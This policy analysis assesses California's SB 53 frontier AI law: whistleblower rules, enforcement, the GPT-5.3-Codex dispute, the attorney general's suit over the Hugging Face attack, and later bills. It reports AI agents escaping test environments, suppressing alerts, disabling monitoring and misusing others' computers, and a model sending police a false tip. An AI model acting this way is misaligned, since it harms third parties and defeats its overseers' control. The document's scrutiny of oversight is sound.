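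*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the legislature's late amendments for narrowing who is eligible for protection. The criticism is fair as it applies to contractors who test models, since they may know better than most employees whether a company has described those tests honestly.

Still, "illusion" goes too far, because SB 53 made it illegal for a company to break its own framework and so gave employees much more that they could safely report. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the main success of the whistleblower provisions. An employee can also report that her company failed to justify a change to its framework or left required information out of a transparency report.

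The internal reporting channel has some sensible details. Companies normally pass reports to their officers and directors, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the employee has accused. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, also describes a yearly written notice of rights that covered employees must acknowledge. However, an employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her name leaked and her manager fired her.

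The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent.

The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The public can't tell whether any employee has made such a report, because the California Legislature exempted employees' reports from public records requests. The first anonymised figures on these reports are due in January 2027.

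Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of checking its accuracy. They studied laws on training data, including another California law, and suggested that people who know a disclosure is wrong, such as data workers and vendors, may have to prompt the checks. SB 53 has much the same gap, and the legislature discouraged some of the people best placed to report inaccurate disclosures by excluding contractors from the law's whistleblower protections.

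Bonta can also investigate on his own initiative, and California's general law lets him issue subpoenas. SB 53 makes those subpoenas more useful by requiring companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. He will need staff who can understand what he receives. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

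In some cases the attorney general would first have to prove that SB 53 covers the company. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Coverage depends on how much computing went into training a model, which is often secret. A company that has published a framework to comply with SB 53, as Anthropic has, would find it awkward to deny in court that the law applies to it, but a company that had published nothing could make the state prove it.

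### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Outsiders made the first public accusation five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI was saying that the model might be able to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

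Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI had not yet published its separate Frontier Governance Framework, and the dispute was over what the Preparedness Framework required.

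OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the company's tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

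The Midas Project disputed both parts of this defence. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not definitively show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

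OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was weak by the company's own account, because it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on tests it hoped would serve as proxies. Its reading of the framework is harder to judge, but OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by writing the autonomy condition into the framework, with a public justification, before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

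SB 53 protects a company that makes a false statement about its compliance in good faith. The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, separately penalizes a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without a good-faith exception. An honest misreading of its own framework would therefore not obviously excuse OpenAI's alleged lapse. But a court would first have to decide what the framework required. If the wording was unclear, the court might interpret it against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or it might refuse to fine a company for missing an unclear standard.

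No court has had to decide the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, it had announced no action on the allegation.

A small group with no inside access could make this accusation within days of the release by comparing the framework with the safety report. It could have done the same before 2026, since OpenAI already published both kinds of document, but SB 53 added the possibility of a fine.

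xAI's unexplained revision of its framework in June 2026 may be a simpler case. The state would need only to show that xAI changed its framework materially and did not publish a justification in time. xAI might reply that it did not count as a large frontier developer, although the law includes affiliates' revenue. Bonta has announced no action on this either. He may be investigating both companies in private, but by the test set out earlier, in which outsiders point to an apparent breach and nothing visible happens, the first year favours the sceptics.

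### The investigation and the lawsuit

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly.

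California Attorney General Bonta sued less than seven weeks later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group, the business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed safeguards when testing them, and used a test environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Bonta rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable.

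The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that SB 53's reporting system had not made public. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Some losses of control are far more serious than others. Some of the 80 may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them. But a regulator would want to know that a company's agents had escaped 80 times, even if every escape was minor, because the next one might be serious.

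Bonta says he still knows too little. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, even subpoenas did not quickly get the state the kind of information that SB 53 was meant to make available without a dispute.

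OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He does not dispute or explain the figure of 80 in the statements she quotes.

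He has a point about other companies. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies four days before Bonta sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. But it was reasonable for Bonta to sue OpenAI first, because hundreds of its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

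The nonprofits cannot seek fines under SB 53, so they are asking for court orders under California's unfair competition law. But private plaintiffs suing under that law must normally show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The attorney general does not have to show this.

### Why Bonta used other laws

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. The complaint's first nine paragraphs, which outline the state's case, do not mention SB 53. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), an official summary of the lawsuit, says the case is about misleading and endangering the public.

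The caption does not rule out a supporting role for SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, so a plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Bonta could argue that a company that broke SB 53 also competed unfairly. But he is not asking for SB 53's own penalty. According to Xinhua, he wants up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law by each defendant, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders requiring OpenAI to stop them.

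For sceptics, the obvious reading is that SB 53 was too weak to use. The law's text gives them good support:

- The penalty section provides only for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates.
- It was debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all, so a lawsuit for failing to report could easily have failed.
- The attack began in an internal test, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases". Bonta would have had trouble identifying a promise that the company had clearly broken.

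SB 53's clause against false statements would have been harder to use in a case about misleading the public than the unfair competition law, because it covers a narrow range of subjects and exempts statements made in good faith. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, whether or not OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, and the statements can be about ordinary security.

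On a more favourable reading, SB 53 helped indirectly, because requiring companies to publish safety promises gives the state more statements to compare with their conduct. Much of the lawsuit makes this kind of comparison. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". *California v. OpenAI*, a commentary by the compliance firm Digital Compliance Bureau, advises other companies to treat their public descriptions of safeguards as claims that a regulator could check against internal records.

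But the complaint refers to warnings and assurances that OpenAI gave over nearly a decade, and long before SB 53, companies could be sued for deceiving the public. An "internal policy" might also be one that OpenAI never published. The favourable reading would be much stronger if the state later used a document that OpenAI published only because of SB 53 to prove that the company had misled people. Based on what is public so far, the sceptics have the better explanation of why Bonta sued as he did.

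The lawsuit may also make companies less candid. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own recent disclosures that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Some lawyers at other companies may now advise publishing less. A state that relies on voluntary disclosures and then uses them in court also needs mandatory disclosures, and the ones SB 53 requires are narrow.

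If Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better or monitor them more closely. Such an order would impose a binding safety requirement on a frontier developer, which the legislature deliberately avoided doing in SB 53. The requirement would apply only to OpenAI and would come after an attack had happened.

### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

Bonta also had authority over OpenAI because he oversees charities in California. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. Bonta could have gone to court to oppose the change, but he agreed not to after OpenAI made several commitments in a memorandum of understanding with his office.

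Two of these commitments directly concern safety. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can block a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. SB 53 requires nothing as strong. A developer must describe its internal governance, but the law does not require it to give anyone the power to stop a release.

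The commitments also bind only OpenAI, and they specify who makes a decision and on what grounds, but not what the decision must be. If the committee had known that agents were escaping and allowed the tests to continue, it would not necessarily have broken the agreement. Bonta could reasonably ask whether the committee was told about the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May 2026 and, if so, how the committee responded.

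Some groups have asked Bonta to use the agreement more actively. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition sent him a letter asking him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its adherence to the memorandum were enough to prevent conflicts of interest. The coalition also asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These requests mainly concerned the charity's money and independence rather than the testing of dangerous models.

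The memorandum makes it harder to judge SB 53's effect from OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI becomes more careful, that may be because of SB 53, the lawsuit or promises that only OpenAI has made.

### What a violation could cost

SB 53 caps the fine for a violation at $1 million, regardless of the company's size. The European Union caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the two caps for companies of different sizes.

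| Annual revenue | SB 53 maximum for one violation | Share of revenue | 3 percent of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2 percent | $15 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01 percent | $300 million |
| $400 billion | $1 million | 0.00025 percent | $12 billion |

For the smallest company in the table, the EU maximum would be the fixed €15 million, as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar. That is at least 15 times the Californian maximum, and the difference grows with a company's revenue. Regulators often impose less than the maximum. Even the full $1 million is only what a company with $400 billion in revenue would take in about every 80 seconds. One SB 53 fine could hardly affect such a company's decisions except through publicity.

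The total could be much larger if a court found many violations. Suppose a developer promises to test every model before release, then releases three untested models and leaves each in use for 100 days. If the court counts the broken promise as one violation, the maximum is $1 million. If it counts each release, the maximum is $3 million. If it counts each day that each model was in use, there are 300 violations and the maximum is $300 million.

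SB 53 does not specify which count is right. Nolan wrote that penalties could depend on how long a company failed to comply, but the penalty section mentions only severity. Other California laws explicitly count each day as a separate violation, so a company could argue that the legislature would have done the same in SB 53 if it had intended to. The first court to impose a fine under SB 53 may therefore also decide how much the law can deter.

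The same uncertainty about how to count violations makes Bonta's choice of the unfair competition law seem less strange. Its maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, 1/400 of SB 53's. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum would total only $400,000. But if OpenAI misled a million Californian customers and a court counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

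In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total came from a very large number of violations of the unfair competition law or a related false advertising law, at $1,250 each. The sceptics were right that SB 53's cap on the penalty for each violation is small for these companies, but this case is a reason to doubt that the cap alone makes the law toothless. However, SB 53 regulates a few documents and incidents, so the state would have far fewer violations to count than under a law about statements to millions of customers.

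Bonta could still add an SB 53 claim to his lawsuit or bring a separate one, but he may have only until February 2027 to do so over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53's penalty section sets no deadline, and California's general deadline for suing over a penalty owed to the state is one year. He has four years to sue under the unfair competition law.

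## Whether stronger rules followed

On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that repeats most of SB 53 and adds a compulsory yearly audit. California had not passed rules as strong by early December, but its lawmakers had just introduced a much stricter bill. OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, was asking the state to strengthen SB 53. It is hard to say how much SB 53 contributed to these developments.

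### California after the Hugging Face attack

On 21 August, a month after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack, its global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger security inside the companies. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

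Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI later backed a version of this. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a developer should promptly notify an organisation if a model in development or testing gets past the organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. SB 53 does not require this. The proposal is still narrow, because it might not cover a model that escaped but only flooded a public website with junk.

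OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported OpenAI's complaint that new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring similar safeguards would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, called this a possible "moat" against smaller developers, though he allowed that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Whatever its motives, legislators who propose a stricter law can now cite OpenAI's request for more regulation.

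California did pass one new law on outside checks that autumn. Newsom signed Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which creates a framework for the state to recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to McNerney's office, so no developer has to submit to an assessment. It may still matter later, because mandatory audits would require competent auditors. A companion bill, AB 1405, would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors, and it had also passed the legislature by September.

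On 27 October, legislators held an oversight hearing on what SB 53 had achieved and questioned executives about cases in which companies had lost control of agents. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised "a package of bills that is comprehensive" as soon as the legislature returned. Anthropic had by then written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. This was a large shift from 2025, when it praised SB 53 for avoiding prescriptive mandates.

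### What AB 1 would change

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December. Her office's summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), presents the bill as a way to strengthen SB 53. Both houses would still have to pass it, and Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

| Duty or power | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
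| Who carries the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incidents to report | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | A wider set, including the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
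| Assessing models for catastrophic risk | As the developer's own framework provides | Compulsory before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | OES could issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it |
| Whistleblowers | Protects mainly employees who handle safety incidents | Stronger protection |

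AB 1 would change which companies carry the heaviest duties. A new company that spends $2 billion a year on training but has sold almost nothing has only light duties under SB 53, however capable its model, but would have all the heaviest duties under AB 1. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also noted that the bill would cover more companies and more of the development process.

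A developer that must report within 24 hours will often know little more than that something has gone wrong. OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face attack weeks after it ended. Such an early report is useful as an alarm if somebody at OES can act on it. OES would also issue the emergency orders, and in August it was still working out how to respond to reports. An order would do little good if it shut down the wrong system or arrived after the agents had finished.

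The embedded evaluators would probably be the biggest change, because the state would assign them and they would already be on site when something went wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face attack was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions OpenAI had agreed to beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

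Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could see of the model it was checking. In one test, a dishonest developer passed off the model's answer to a different question as its real answer, and access to the model's internal calculations made a decisive difference. Access helped less in a test of whether four large language models were lying, where some internal access was valuable but deeper access added little. These were simulations, and most of the models were tiny, but they suggest that an evaluator who can only ask a model questions could miss a good deal. Evaluators inside a company can get internal access more easily, but Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that outside auditors may be more independent.

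State senators introduced companion bills the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The shutdown plans resemble a requirement in SB 1047. That requirement seemed to have been abandoned as recently as June 2026, when CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found it in none of the newer state bills.

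### What Illinois added

In December 2025, New York enacted its RAISE Act, which is much like SB 53, and Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds, ten framework topics and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. Its engrossed text also lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported in Illinois for the same reasons as in California.

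The main addition is that, from 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with its duties, including following its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents. Its report must describe and explain any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

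An audit of this kind could have been useful in the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over whether the company had followed its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor would have had to examine the question with access to OpenAI's records and publish an answer.

But the auditor mostly checks whether a company has kept its promises. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The audit may also give companies another reason to keep their promises vague. The industry group TechNet objected that Illinois was asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

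Illinois also shortened the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and raised the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million, keeping $1 million for the first. Under the engrossed text, large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state from 2027. The framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

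Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described three serious proposals from its members. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. None would override stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 against making SB 53 the national standard, and any of these bills would avoid that outcome if passed in its current form.

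### Whether SB 53 caused any of this

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and co-authors make the fullest case that SB 53 is "a critical first step" that others should follow. They argue that a government facing a fast-moving technology should first make companies produce evidence, then build the means to check it, and then use what it learns to write firmer rules. They credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. They recommend that California next build up independent evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research.

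Those recommendations are close to what AB 1 and its companion bills proposed a month later, but the resemblance does not show that SB 53 led to the new bills. As examples of how the danger has grown, the Carnegie report cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. SB 53's reporting system played little part in revealing such break-ins.

An alternative explanation is that the July attack moved legislators and would have done so whatever California had passed the year before. Statements and actions by the people involved strongly support this. Bauer-Kahan's office cites the attack in its case for AB 1. OpenAI asked for amendments a month after admitting responsibility, and Lehane wrote that, because of a "recent jump in capabilities", the company now backed some bills it had previously declined to endorse. When SB 813 was signed, McNerney welcomed it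 by saying that "just this week" people had learned of real threats from AI agents.

The attack cannot explain Illinois's law, however, because Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 three days before the agents began attacking Hugging Face, and the legislature had finished with the bill in June. Other dangers reported in the news may have built support for the bill. At the signing, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned a mass shooting he called AI-inspired, an attack on a water utility, and Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking ability.

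Still, SB 53 clearly influenced the Illinois law. Whole passages are the same, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thought the California, New York and Illinois laws looked intentionally coordinated. The shared text probably also made the bill easier to pass, because companies were already complying with most of it in California and had less reason to object. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Illinois already had a bill that included audits in 2025, so something might have passed without SB 53, but it is unlikely to have passed so easily.

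At the signing, which took place before the attack, Wisor called SB 315 "a huge step forward" and said the next step would be for outsiders to evaluate the models' risks and judge when the models were ready for release. Five months later, his organisation and Encode AI, which had both co-sponsored SB 53, co-sponsored AB 1. Before July, at least some of SB 53's backers were therefore already planning to go further, and the attack gave them a much better opportunity to do so.

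The most plausible account is that SB 53 played a smaller part in California. Lawmakers frightened by the attack could have revived SB 1047, but with SB 53 in place they could instead amend a law that already had definitions, an agency to receive reports and an attorney general to enforce it. They could also question an OES official, who told them in August that the attack had not met the reporting threshold and so identified a specific defect for them to fix.

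That helped Bauer-Kahan, but it is not quite what SB 53's supporters had forecast. The law's visible failure to cover the year's most alarming event contributed more to AB 1 than the evidence it produced, the duties it imposed or the example it set. Reason Foundation, which wanted to stop at disclosure for the time being, came closer when it warned that a disappointing law could push legislators toward stricter regulation.

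### What each of the four routes left behind

Of the possible routes to stronger rules, the evidence produced under SB 53 has had the least visible effect so far. Bauer-Kahan's office supports AB 1 by citing what companies disclosed voluntarily and noting that SB 53 may not have required any of it. The office's summary cites no framework, transparency report or incident report. Zhu's count of unannounced changes to frameworks would be useful to anyone drafting an amendment, but the summary doesn't address such changes. Evidence from SB 53 could soon play a larger role, since OES and the attorney general are due to send the legislature their first reports in January 2027 and AB 1 will be under debate for months after that.

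There is slight evidence that companies' promises are turning into legal duties. OpenAI tightened its own monitoring after the summer's incidents, then asked California to make monitoring mandatory for all developers. Lehane wrote that the company had introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before wider internal use of its Astra model. AB 1 would similarly require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. But OpenAI adopted and announced these practices in response to its own failures. No legislator appears to have turned a promise from an SB 53 framework into a requirement, and no court has yet used one to decide what reasonable care means.

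The best evidence that stronger rules followed is that another state started from California's text and added outside checks before its 2026 session ended, as the forecast required. According to Terms.Law (2026), Anthropic has pursued this deliberately by endorsing SB 53 and then backing stronger bills in one state after another. But California's example was not enough by itself. Michigan's bill also includes audits, and CSIS found in June that it was nowhere near passing.

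It is too early to say much about expertise. The Department of Technology was due to recommend new definitions by 1 January 2027, and Bauer-Kahan proposed a new threshold for large developers without waiting for its recommendations. Newsom's September order asked state agencies for further recommendations, which legislators may still use. OES does seem to be gaining people who know the subject. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the agency.

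### Where SB 53 held stricter rules back

New York is the clearest case of SB 53 limiting how strict later rules became. Its legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, three months before SB 53 became law. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul tried to replace much of that bill with California's text, as Transformer reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. The final amendment copied large parts of SB 53 almost word for word. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so the San Francisco Public Press slightly overstated the similarity when it considered the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says an audit requirement had been removed under industry influence.

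The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the two states' harmonization in February because it spared developers a substantial extra burden and undercut the argument that Congress had to override many conflicting state laws. This was a real advantage, since New York's stricter bill, had it survived, might have strengthened the campaign for a federal law overriding all such state laws. Companies were also lobbying hard against the bill, so Hochul might have weakened it even if SB 53 had not given her a respectable model for the changes.

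OpenAI's position on a Massachusetts bill is less clear. The bill would require leading developers to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Yet Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI supported the legislation's independent audits. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have supported the audits but opposed other parts of the bill. Its strategy is for states to converge on common rules that Congress can later adopt, and a company could easily use that strategy to resist any state that goes further. Lehane denied that this was the intention, writing that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

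CSIS noticed a broader pattern in which modest bills that reflected industry practice became law and more demanding ones failed. The resistance to demanding bills predates any precedent SB 53 may have set, since SB 1047 failed a year before SB 53 passed.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Opponents of AB 1 could likewise argue that California should give its transparency law more time. Nobody prominent seems to have made that argument about AB 1 yet, but the bill was introduced only on 7 December, and SB 53 did not lose its own audit requirement until the last weeks of its session.
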